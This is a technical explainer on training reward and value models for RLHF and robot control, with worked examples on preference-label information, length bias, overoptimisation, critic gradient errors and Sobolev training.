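# Training reward and value models with signals beyond preference labels

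## What do preference labels teach a reward model, and what do they leave open?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good sense of what to leave out of a summary. People compare pairs of responses, a network learns from the comparisons to score responses, and reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. The method first became popular on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later applied it to language models (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). Comparisons cost money and each one provides very little information, so researchers have looked for other signals to train on alongside them.

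### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training usually starts from a language model that already imitates demonstrations of good answers. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person or another AI model) marks the better one. This record is a preference label, and the network that learns from these labels is the reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common design, in which the reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top. This layer turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x.

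In the next stage the reward model stays fixed. The policy, which is the model now in training, writes responses to a stream of prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Without this penalty, the policy can drift into text unlike anything the annotators judged, where the scores are unreliable.

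Some algorithms add a value model, or critic, which predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists four models in PPO's training loop: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, and the value model. Newer algorithms such as GRPO and RLOO have no value model and instead compare several responses to the same prompt. According to the publisher Manning's summary of the book, these methods are making value estimates less central to current language models.

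### The Bradley-Terry loss

Getting from "A beat B" to a score takes some assumption about how judges choose. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each response i has a hidden strength p(i) > 0 and a judge picks i over j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by the first strength, and the probability becomes

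P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j))) = σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where σ is the logistic function. Maximum likelihood then asks for the network parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores two responses at 3 and 1. The gap is 2, and σ(2) = 0.88, so the model predicts that annotators will pick the first response 88% of the time. If the annotator picked the first, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator picked the second, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly reduces the gap between the two scores.

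If the scores were 103 and 101, the gap would still be 2, the prediction would still be 0.88, and the loss would be the same. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the labels don't determine the zero point. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. So if a poem scores 5 and a piece of code written for another prompt scores 3, that is no evidence that the poem is better.

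### One comparison, one bit at most

A label with two possible values cannot carry more than one bit. If the first response wins with probability p, the uncertainty that the label removes is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which peaks at exactly 1 when p = ½. The information that a label gives about the underlying scores cannot exceed the entropy of the label, so one bit is the ceiling.

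A label saying which of two responses is better conveys at most one bit, and real labels convey much less because judges are noisy. If two responses have true scores that differ by 2, and nothing indicates beforehand which is better, the annotator picks the better one 88% of the time. The label leaves H(0.88) = 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so it conveys only 0.47 bits. A ranking also conveys less than its number of pairs suggests. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, ranked up to nine responses per prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, but they have only 9! possible orders, so ranking them conveys at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits.

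Preference labels provide little information in total. WebGPT, a public dataset of human judgements on long answers to questions, has 19,600 comparisons, which at one bit each is under 2.5 kilobytes. So little data can train a network with billions of parameters only because the network has already learned many features in pretraining, and the labels are needed only to identify which ones matter. When two features rise and fall together in the data, it is impossible to tell from the labels which one matters.

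### Quality and length

A toy dataset shows the problem. In it, an answer's quality is the number of correct and relevant points it makes, and every point takes 100 words.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Gap in points | Gap in length (hundreds of words) | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points, 400 words | 2 points, 200 words | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 points, 300 words | 2 points, 200 words | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
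| 5 points, 500 words | 2 points, 200 words | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

On this dataset, a reward model that scores answers by their number of points produces the same score gap on every pair as one that scores them by their length in hundreds of words. The two models therefore make the same predictions and have the same loss, so no statistic on this dataset can distinguish them.

The two models then score two new answers, a tight one with 4 points in 200 words and a padded one with 2 points in 600 words. The points model scores them 4 and 2 and predicts that judges will choose the tight answer with probability 0.88. The length model scores them 2 and 6 and puts that probability at 0.02. Blends of the two features fit the training pairs just as well, but a blend ranks the tight answer first only if more than two thirds of its weight is on points. Gradient descent will not find such a blend if both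 weights start at zero. The two features differ by the same amount in each training pair, so each step raises both weights equally, and the trained model scores the tight answer below the padded one.

More pairs of the same kind would only repeat the ambiguity. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a family of simple models, reliance on a spurious feature can persist even with unlimited preference data, because it comes from the distribution of the pairs, not their number. The analysis covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly from comparisons with the same logistic loss, and assumes a policy that is log-linear in fixed features. The paper studies adding ties as a remedy. For example, a tie could be two answers with the same points but different lengths, with the winner chosen by a coin flip. The expected loss on that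 pair is lowest when the score gap is zero, so training pushes the length weight towards zero without changing the points weight. This requires someone to know beforehand that length is the feature to vary.

Much of this was happening in practice in 2023. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on length, then ran PPO on it. A panel of simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 64% and 63%. The team acknowledged that the simulated annotators may themselves favour length. Balancing the WebGPT training pairs by length removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

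The length bias has reversed in some newer models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be long or short, and found a significant length effect in all five. An older model rewarded verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to counter verbosity, penalised it enough to score some short wrong answers above long correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Bu and colleagues, who found that two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. Length sometimes indicates quality, and a blanket correction discards that information.

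### What the policy update reads

To treat writing as a sequence of decisions, Chaudhari and colleagues let the state be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action the next token. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on. Wolfe, in *Policy Gradients*, quotes the identity behind most value learning in plain words: a state is worth the reward it brings now plus the value of wherever one lands next. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this into a training rule. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error

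δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is a discount on later rewards, and moves V(s) a little way towards r + γV(s′). In RLHF the reward model's score normally arrives only after the last token, so r is zero until then, apart from the KL penalty. If the critic values a half-finished answer at 0.4 and the same answer one token later at 0.7, then with γ = 1 the error is 0.3, and a step size of 0.1 lifts the first estimate to 0.43. The target contains the critic's own guess, so mistakes travel backwards through the response along with the signal.

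The policy has its own rule. Its expected reward is the sum over responses of π(y | x) · r(x, y), where π is the policy's probability of writing y. Differentiating with respect to the policy's parameters θ, and using the fact that ∇π = π ∇log π, gives the policy gradient:

∇ expected reward = average over sampled y of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x).

Policy-gradient training samples responses and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Suppose a policy has a single parameter z and writes response A with probability σ(z) and response B otherwise, starting at even odds. The derivative of log π with respect to z is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, a sample of A contributes 1 to the update and a sample of B contributes 0, for an average of 0.5. Adding 10 to both scores changes the contributions to 6 and −5, but the average is still 0.5. Bradley-Terry leaves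 the zero point of the reward open, and this example shows that shifting it does not change the average update. The shift does make single samples much noisier, so algorithms subtract a baseline, which in PPO comes from the value model.

The reward enters this formula as a number. Standard policy gradient training differentiates the policy's log-probabilities and uses only the reward model's output, so a lookup table with the same scores would produce exactly the same updates. It uses neither the reward model's parameter gradient nor its input gradient. The parameter gradient describes how the score changes when the network's weights change, and fitting the model to comparisons depends on it. The input gradient describes how the score changes when the response changes and the weights stay fixed. A reward model whose input gradients are nonsense can still train a good policy, provided that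 it scores the sampled responses correctly. Input gradients matter a great deal in some robot control algorithms, which differentiate a critic with respect to the action.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model that scores length as if it were quality does little damage until the policy's answers stop resembling those in the training pairs. Lambert writes that in such runs the training reward usually keeps rising while evaluations of actual quality peak and then decline. This is called overoptimisation, and measuring it with people is expensive because it takes fresh human judgements at every stage of training.

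Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labelling with a design that later work has copied. They replaced the human labeller with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against a proxy and measured the gold score as optimisation progressed. They optimised with either reinforcement learning, using PPO, or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

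With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is roughly the early rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which exploiting the proxy reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum best-of-n score of α²/4β at d = α/2β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

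Larger proxies had smaller β. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that it stopped the policy sooner on the same curve but didn't raise the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They attribute most of the decline to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. Their example is answer length, which may indicate quality in the training data but not outside it.

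These were GPT-3-era models, and a gold model cannot reproduce the gap between what annotators mark and what they want. Still, the shape of the curves has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew only as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, this fits only slightly better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but both are very slow, and growth in proportion to M or √M fits badly.

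Their theory assumes that the reward of one response carries no information about the reward of another. Under that assumption, the number of responses compared caps the gain, even if annotators gave each of those responses an exact score. For large M, richer labels on the same responses could therefore beat well-chosen comparisons by a factor of at most √2. But a reward model is useful only because the assumption is false, so if richer signals help, most of the benefit should come from what a label on one response implies about the others.

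### Signals to add to comparisons

- Derivatives of the target function, which specify how a score or value should change as the state, action or response changes.
- Local edits to a text, where one thing changes and the rest stays the same. The ties of Moya and colleagues belong here, and in the toy dataset a single comparison of the tight answer with the padded one would do.
- Further reward models trained on the same labels, whose disagreement can flag responses that the labels did not settle.
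- Auxiliary targets. Early verifiers for school mathematics, for example, kept predicting the next token while they learned to judge solutions.
- Richer feedback from annotators: ratings, strength of preference, or a verdict on each step of an argument. More detail does not always pay. According to Lambert, Meta used strength of preference to train Llama 2's reward model and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.
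- Denser targets for the value model, so that it need not work back from one score at the end of a long response.

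## When are the gradients of a learned reward or value model wrong?

The usual RLHF update needs a reward model's scores and not its slopes, but many algorithms for robot control depend on slopes. In these algorithms the critic is a network Q(s, a) that predicts the total reward after taking action a in state s, and the policy outputs a single action π(s) instead of a distribution. The deterministic policy gradient theorem then gives the update:

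∇ expected reward = average over states of ∇π(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a), at a = π(s).

The factor ∇ₐQ is the action gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action raises the reward fastest. The theorem is about the true Q, but in practice the algorithm uses the gradient of a network trained only to predict Q's values. Such a network can have a small error in every value and still have a large error in its gradient.

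### An accurate model with the wrong slope

Suppose an action is a single number a and its true reward is f(a) = 2a − a², which peaks at 1 when a = 1 and has slope 2 − 2a. The learned model is f(a) + 0.01 sin(200a). Its value error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope error is 0.01 × 200 × cos(200a) = 2 cos(200a), which reaches 2.

| Action | True reward | Learned reward | True slope | Learned slope |
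|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.487 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 1.03 | −0.97 |
| 0.503 | 0.753 | 0.754 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 0.707 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.59 | −1.41 |

In all three rows the model's values are right to within 0.001 because the ripple is close to zero, but the ripple is also steepest there, so it distorts the slope most. At a = 0.487 the true reward rises as the action increases, while the model's prediction falls. The learned slope has the wrong sign for about 32% of the actions between 0 and 2. Gradient ascent on the model with small steps from a = 0.5 stops at a peak of the ripple at a = 0.513, where the true reward is only 0.76.

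The same model works well for an algorithm that uses only its values. It correctly ranks any two actions whose true rewards differ by more than 0.02. If a policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its actions, its average policy-gradient update follows the slope of the model averaged over that noise, which removes almost all of the ripple.

A small value error guarantees a small slope error only if the error's curvature is also limited. If the error never exceeds ε and its second derivative never exceeds K, an inequality of Landau and Hadamard limits the slope error to √(2εK). For the ripple, K is 0.01 × 200² = 400, which allows a slope error of up to 2.8. With K = 2, the limit would be 0.2. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, so a ripple this fast is a worst case.

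### The loss does not constrain derivatives

A value model can fit its training samples exactly and still have the wrong gradients, because training penalises only errors in value at those samples, and infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2024) illustrates this with two curves fitted to the same samples of 1/(1 + 25x²). Both have zero error at the samples, but their slopes there can differ from each other and from the true slope. Reward models have the same problem because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of the responses annotators compared.

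Balduzzi and Ghifary raised this problem with critics early on, in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015). Theory guarantees that a critic's action gradient produces the correct policy update only if the critic minimises the squared error of that gradient and the gradient has a particular linear form that depends on the policy. TD learning minimises an error in values instead, and deep networks do not have the linear form. Balduzzi and Ghifary thought it intuitively plausible that a critic's gradient would approximate the true one, but pointed out that this is not guaranteed. The direct remedy is to train on derivatives too, where they are available.

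GProp, an algorithm that trains a separate network to predict the gradient, was tested on recordings from two robot arms. The policy had to output seven joint torques, and its reward was minus the squared distance to the correct torques, so the true gradient was known exactly. The normalised squared error of GProp's predicted gradient fell below 0.005 on both arms, while that of a rival algorithm, COPDAC-Q, ended at 0.03 on one arm and 0.07 on the other. This is good evidence that a network can learn gradients. It doesn't show how wrong an ordinary critic's gradients are, because COPDAC-Q derives its gradient from a function tied to the policy's own parameters instead of differentiating an ordinary critic.

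### ReLU networks are piecewise linear

Many critics are built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. The curvature is infinite at each jump, so the inequality above gives no limit. Balduzzi and Ghifary argue that this makes critics' gradients especially unreliable, although they did not measure the effect.

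The example of 2a − a² suggests that, even for the same largest value error, how wrong the gradient is depends on how the model's linear pieces are arranged. If the pieces join points on the true curve at intervals of 0.2 in a, the largest value error is 0.01, the same as for the ripple. The slope error is at most 0.2, and the direction of improvement can be wrong only close to the peak. If the model instead zigzags between 0.01 below the curve and 0.01 above it, in pieces 0.01 wide, the largest value error is still 0.01, but the slope error is about 2.

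### Inputs outside the training data

A slope can also be wrong because the values are wrong. Suppose the training data cover only actions from 0 to 0.8, and the model joins points on the curve with straight lines as before. The last line has slope 0.6, and it continues past 0.8 if no unit in the network switches on or off there. At a = 2 the model predicts a reward of 1.68 and a slope of +0.6, while the true reward is 0 and the true slope is −2. A policy that follows this gradient increases its action until it reaches the largest one the environment allows.

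Gao and colleagues saw something similar in language models, where the policy moved away from the responses used to train the proxy reward model. A robot that keeps learning as it acts can recover, because it tries the large actions and the critic then trains on rewards that are lower than it predicted. A reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains cannot be corrected this way.

The nearest measurements are in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which used PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, to train simulated walking robots. It compared the value network's predictions with the returns that the policy actually obtained. The relative error was small on the state-action pairs used for training but about 50% on held-out pairs. The network still predicted its training target well on the held-out pairs, but that target is partly built from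 the network's earlier estimates, so a low training loss was poor evidence of accurate values. The held-out pairs came from the same tasks, and the error would presumably be larger on inputs further from the training data.

Ilyas and colleagues studied policy gradients, not the critic's gradient with respect to its input. On Humanoid, the hardest of their three tasks, they approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and calculated its cosine similarity to estimates from smaller samples, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. At about 2,000 pairs, the usual batch size, the similarity was low and sometimes zero or negative. It also fell as training went on.

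The policies still improved. Sampling noise varies between batches and partly cancels over many updates, but a ripple in a critic's output keeps pushing the same action in the same wrong direction until the critic changes. Used as a baseline, the value network reduced the noise much less than a value function fitted to five million pairs, yet agents trained without any baseline received almost ten times less reward. These networks had two layers of 64 units, so the figures are more useful as a record of those experiments than as estimates for current systems.

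### The true function is discontinuous or chaotic

Exact derivatives can mislead too. Robotics researchers have built differentiable simulators, which return the exact derivative of a simulated outcome with respect to the policy's parameters. These derivatives are awkward to use when objects collide or slip, because a tiny change in the action can then change the outcome abruptly.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, illustrate the problem using a step function. The reward is 1 if θ + w ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, where θ is the parameter to improve and w is Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 1 and θ = 0, the expected reward is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to θ is 0.40. But each sample lands on a flat part of the step, where the derivative is zero, so averaging the sample derivatives gives zero however many samples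 there are. This estimate is wrong, but it looks completely reliable because it has no variance. The score-function estimate, which here is the average of reward times w, gives the correct 0.40.

Many simulators replace the step with a steep ramp. With a ramp 0.001 wide, the derivative is 1,000 for about one sample in 2,500 and zero for the others. The average derivative is now correct, but 96% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias" and propose a mixture of the two estimators that guards against it. They warn against choosing the mixture by measured variance alone, because that favours the estimate whose samples are all zero.

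Chaotic systems have the opposite problem, since their derivatives are too large. The derivative of a late reward with respect to an early action contains one factor for each step between them. If each step magnifies a small disturbance by 10%, a hundred steps magnify it almost 14,000 times. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) differentiated through simulations of Ant, a four-legged robot. The loss looked smooth when averaged over random seeds, but the variance of its gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. They also plotted a parabola with a ripple on it, much like the example above, and smoothed it with Gaussian noise. As they increased the ripple's frequency, the variance of the gradient estimate based on exact derivatives kept growing, while the variance of the estimate based on the function's values stayed constant.

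The usual first remedy for large gradients is to clip them. *PIPPS* (2019) argues that clipping limits the size of a step but does not correct a direction that has become random. A humanoid experiment in *∇Mimic* (2026) had a different problem. In the update that stopped training, one sample out of 131,072 had a gradient 2.2 billion times the median, although the median and the 99.9th percentile had stayed flat until then. Clipping the gradient of the whole batch would have shrunk every other sample's contribution to almost nothing.

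It is not settled whether bias or variance does more harm in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, report strong results on robot control tasks from weighting the two estimators by the inverse of their variance at each step, with no test for discontinuities. This is close to the practice that Suh and colleagues warned against, so the problem they described may be uncommon on those tasks. The answer also depends on the motion. In one test from *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), the spread of gradients grew with time for a chain bouncing between two walls, but not for a chain that hit one wall and left. The survey recommends comparing the variance of the exact gradient with that of a value-based estimate at the intended simulation length.

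A critic avoids some of these problems because it learns from returns over many noisy runs, which smooths out jumps, and because its action gradient is not a product over time steps. But the policy then depends on the gradient of a fitted network.

### Estimating the slope from values

If a critic's values are better than its slopes, the policy update can use the values to estimate the slope. Saglam and Kalogerias draw a random Gaussian direction u, evaluate the critic at the policy's action a and at a + μu, and replace the action gradient with

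(Q(s, a + μu) − Q(s, a)) / μ · u.

This is a zeroth-order estimate, meaning that it involves no derivative of the critic. The step size μ controls a trade-off. Apart from constants, their limit on the error of the resulting policy gradient is

√p · (ε/μ + Gμ),

where p is the number of action dimensions, ε is the critic's typical value error near the policy's actions, and G limits how fast the true slope can change. A large μ dilutes the value error, and a small μ keeps the estimate local. In the ripple example, ε is at most 0.01 and G is 2, so the best choice is μ = √(ε/G) ≈ 0.07. The average slope error is then at most 0.28, compared with 2 for the critic's own derivative. With μ = 0.01, the limit rises to 1.02.

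Saglam and Kalogerias tested the method on six simulated robots against TD3, a standard algorithm that follows the critic's action gradient, and SAC, another common baseline. Over ten random seeds, their method was significantly better on three robots and about equal on the other three. On Ant, it averaged 5,285 points, compared with 4,225 for TD3. Results got worse when μ fell below 0.1, as expected from the ε/μ term. Some of the gain could come from slower policy updates. Their table of settings lists a learning rate of 0.00005 for their policy network and 0.0003 for all the other networks, although they write that only the gradient calculation differed from TD3.

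The main drawback is noise. Even with a perfect critic and a very small μ, an estimate from one random direction has a variance of p + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient, where p is the number of action dimensions. On Humanoid, which has 17 action dimensions, the factor is 18, and the method learned more slowly than TD3. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to a critic too small for its 393 inputs, but the sampling noise may have contributed. Corrupted rewards also slowed their method noticeably, though it still finished ahead. Estimating the gradient from values also doesn't help where the values are wrong, as they are outside the training data.

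### Control that allows for gradient error

*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (Qi, 2025) still uses the value function's gradient to choose actions, but allows for the gradient being wrong. The value function predicts future cost, and its state gradient is the rate at which that cost changes as the state moves. An imaginary adversary can add any error δ of length up to ε to this gradient, and the controller minimises the cost under the worst δ. If the state is moving with velocity v, the error changes the predicted rate of cost by δ · v, which is at most ε‖v‖. To a first approximation, the controller is therefore penalised for moving fast, because an error in the gradient does more harm the further the state moves. The penalty has another term if the adversary can also disturb the motion.

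Guarding against gradient uncertainty makes the mathematics much harder. In the standard textbook case of linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the value function is ordinarily quadratic and the control rule is linear. Qi proves that with any amount of gradient uncertainty, the value function is no longer quadratic. The corrections then have to be computed numerically, and doing this on a grid becomes infeasible beyond three or four state dimensions.

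A practical version adds the penalty to TD3's policy loss. Calculating the penalty requires a model of the dynamics, which Qi assumed was known. In the only task tested, swinging up a pendulum, the penalty made training much steadier over ten seeds, while plain TD3 failed on some seeds. The penalty didn't clearly improve robustness when Qi added noise to the trained policies' actions. Plain TD3's average reward fell slightly less as the noise increased, although its results varied much more between seeds.

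The pendulum is one of the easiest continuous-control tasks, so TD3's failures there are a little surprising and may reflect a weak baseline. The penalty also uses the critic's gradient with respect to the state, whereas TD3 updates its policy using the gradient with respect to the action. Even if training is also steadier on harder tasks, that would not show that the method had corrected errors in the action gradient.

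## How does training on derivatives reduce the data a model needs?

A network trained only to match a function's values can still get its slopes wrong. Where the target function's slopes are available, developers can train the network on those too. This corrects the slopes and can also make the network's values more accurate, because the slope at a point shows how the function changes nearby. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) named the method after Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values.

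Fitting a curve to values and slopes together is a classical problem, older than the name "Sobolev training". Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, trace its statistical study back at least to Kimeldorf and Wahba. Two neural network methods from the early 1990s train derivatives towards zero. In tangent propagation, a designer chooses a change that should not affect the output, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit, and training pushes the output's derivative in that direction towards zero. Double backpropagation pushes the whole input gradient of the loss towards zero. Both methods favour flatness, whereas Sobolev training uses the target's actual slopes, which may be steep.

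### The loss and its second backward pass

For a target f and a network m, the usual form of the loss is

loss = sum over training points x of (m(x) − f(x))² + γ ‖∇m(x) − ∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the input and γ sets the weight on slopes. Ordinary training runs the network forwards to get m(x), then backwards to find how the loss changes with the weights. Here the loss also contains ∇m(x), which itself comes from a backward pass. Each training step therefore computes the value, then the input gradient, and then differentiates through both calculations to update the weights. Huge and Savine (2020), in *Differential Machine Learning*, treat the first backward pass as a second network that shares its weights with the original. They call the pair a twin network, and training backpropagates through the whole of it.

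A network with one hidden unit, m(x) = w · g(ux + b), has slope wu · g′(ux + b), and the derivative of that slope with respect to the bias b is wu · g″(ux + b). If g is a ReLU, g″ is zero everywhere except at the hinge, so an error in the slope never moves b. The same is true of deep ReLU networks, where slope errors adjust the weights and only value errors adjust the biases. *Applying Deep Learning to Calibrate Stochastic Volatility Models* (2023) rules out ReLU for twin networks because its derivative jumps, but Czarnecki and colleagues used ReLU networks throughout and got good results. They used only first derivatives, since the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere.

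A network with many outputs has a gradient for each one. One of Czarnecki and colleagues' Atari policies had six actions and took four frames of 84 × 84 pixels as input, so the Jacobian, the full table of derivatives, had about 169,000 entries and needed six backward passes. To reduce this to one pass, they draw a random unit vector v with one entry per output and match only the gradient of v · m(x), where m(x) is the network's output. With a squared error, the average over v is the full squared error divided by the number of outputs, so apart from that constant factor, the method only adds noise.

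### Counting constraints

In d dimensions, a function's value at a point is one number and its gradient is d numbers, so a point labeled with both supplies d + 1 numbers. One such point is enough to determine a linear function, while values alone would require d + 1 points.

A polynomial of degree n in one variable has n + 1 coefficients. Values and slopes at k points give 2k equations, so ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉ points are necessary to determine the polynomial, and they are also sufficient. If two polynomials of degree at most n agree in value and slope at k points, their difference has a double root at each point, or 2k roots counted with multiplicity. A non-zero polynomial of degree at most n has at most n roots, so the two polynomials must be identical when 2k is at least n + 1.

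The paper by Czarnecki and colleagues gives ⌈n/2⌉ instead, which is the same number when n is odd but one too few when n is even. For a quadratic, their formula gives one point, which is not enough. The reward in the earlier ripple example, 2a − a², has value 0 and slope 2 at a = 0. So does every function of the form 2a + ca², including a straight line (c = 0) and an upward-opening parabola (c = 1). A second point is enough to determine c. The reward at a = 1 is 1, so 2 + c = 1 and c = −1.

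The saving can be larger for other families of functions. A value and a slope at one point determine the mean and spread of a Gaussian bell curve, but two values may not. For example, the curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has the same heights at 0 and 3 as the curve with mean 2.85 and standard deviation 1.64. If a function in d dimensions is made of linear pieces with known edges, one value and gradient determine each piece, while values alone would require d + 1 points per piece.

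Czarnecki and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that derivatives could cut the data a ReLU network needs by a factor of d + 1, because these networks are also made of linear pieces. The actual saving may differ because the pieces share weights, so they are not separate unknowns to fit one by one. Their edges also move during training, and a gradient inside a piece doesn't show where the piece ends. Most targets are curved, so even an exact slope is a good guide only near the point where it was measured.

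### What a network can match

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate any smooth function and its first derivatives as closely as desired on a bounded region. The proof excludes the hinges, where the network has no derivative. The wrong slopes described in the previous section therefore come from training, not from a limit on what ReLU networks can represent.

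Derivative targets must also be consistent with the value targets. Suppose the targets are a value of 0 and a slope of 1 everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1. If a smooth function's values stay within e of 0, it rises by at most 2e across the interval. If its slopes also stay within e of 1, it rises by at least 1 − e. Both can hold only if e is at least 1/3, so every smooth function misses at least one of the targets by 1/3 or more somewhere. By a general theorem, any such mismatch puts a positive lower bound on the error.

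On a finite training set, a model can reach zero loss even when the value and derivative targets contradict each other. A sawtooth that climbs through zero with slope 1 at every training point, and drops back in between, fits the contradictory targets perfectly. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that some ReLU network can fit any values and gradients at finitely many points. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cocola and Hand, 2020) shows that an idealised form of gradient descent finds such a fit for directional derivatives, if the network has two layers and is wide enough and the points are far enough apart. Zero training loss is therefore no evidence that the derivative targets were right, and detecting the sawtooth requires held-out points.

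### The original experiments

Czarnecki and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on seven two-dimensional functions commonly used to test optimisers. The training sets had 20, 100 or 10,000 random points. On six of the functions, adding gradients greatly reduced the error on new points, often by orders of magnitude. The benefit was largest with few points but persisted at 10,000. Both networks were trained on the same number of points, so the one with gradients received three numbers per point instead of one. This comparison is fair when gradients take little extra effort to obtain. When they take a lot, the network with gradients should be compared with one trained on values at more points.

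The exception was Ackley's function, a broad bowl covered in cosine ripples. Training on gradients increased the error when there were few points and reduced it when there were enough. The ripples repeat every unit in both directions, so the 10 × 10 region contains 100 cells. Twenty points cover at most a fifth of the cells, and the gradient at each point mostly depends on which side of a ripple the point landed on. Ten thousand points put about 100 in each cell, which is enough for the gradients to trace the ripples. Training on gradients reduces the data needed only if the gradients stay roughly constant over the distance between points.

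Their next experiment was distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a trained one. The teachers were agents that played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and the students trained on varying fractions of 100,000 recorded frames. Students that also matched the teacher's projected gradients came closer to its action probabilities on held-out episodes, particularly with little data. The gain was small on Pong, where most actions make no difference and the teacher's policy is nearly uniform. The team measured agreement with the teacher, not game scores, so how much better the students would have played is unclear.

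In a third set of experiments, a model trained only on values had slopes almost as useful as those of a model trained on both values and slopes, in contrast to the ripple example. A side network predicted an image classifier's loss from its intermediate activity, and the gradient of that prediction replaced the true gradient in training the earlier layers. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a side network trained only on gradients led to 88.5% accuracy at best, one trained only on loss values to 93.2%, and one trained on both to 93.5%. Adding values to gradients therefore helped much more than adding gradients to values. On ImageNet, with the classifier split into four parts, adding gradients to values raised top-five accuracy from 86.9% to 87.4%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary backpropagation.

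### How far the saving extends

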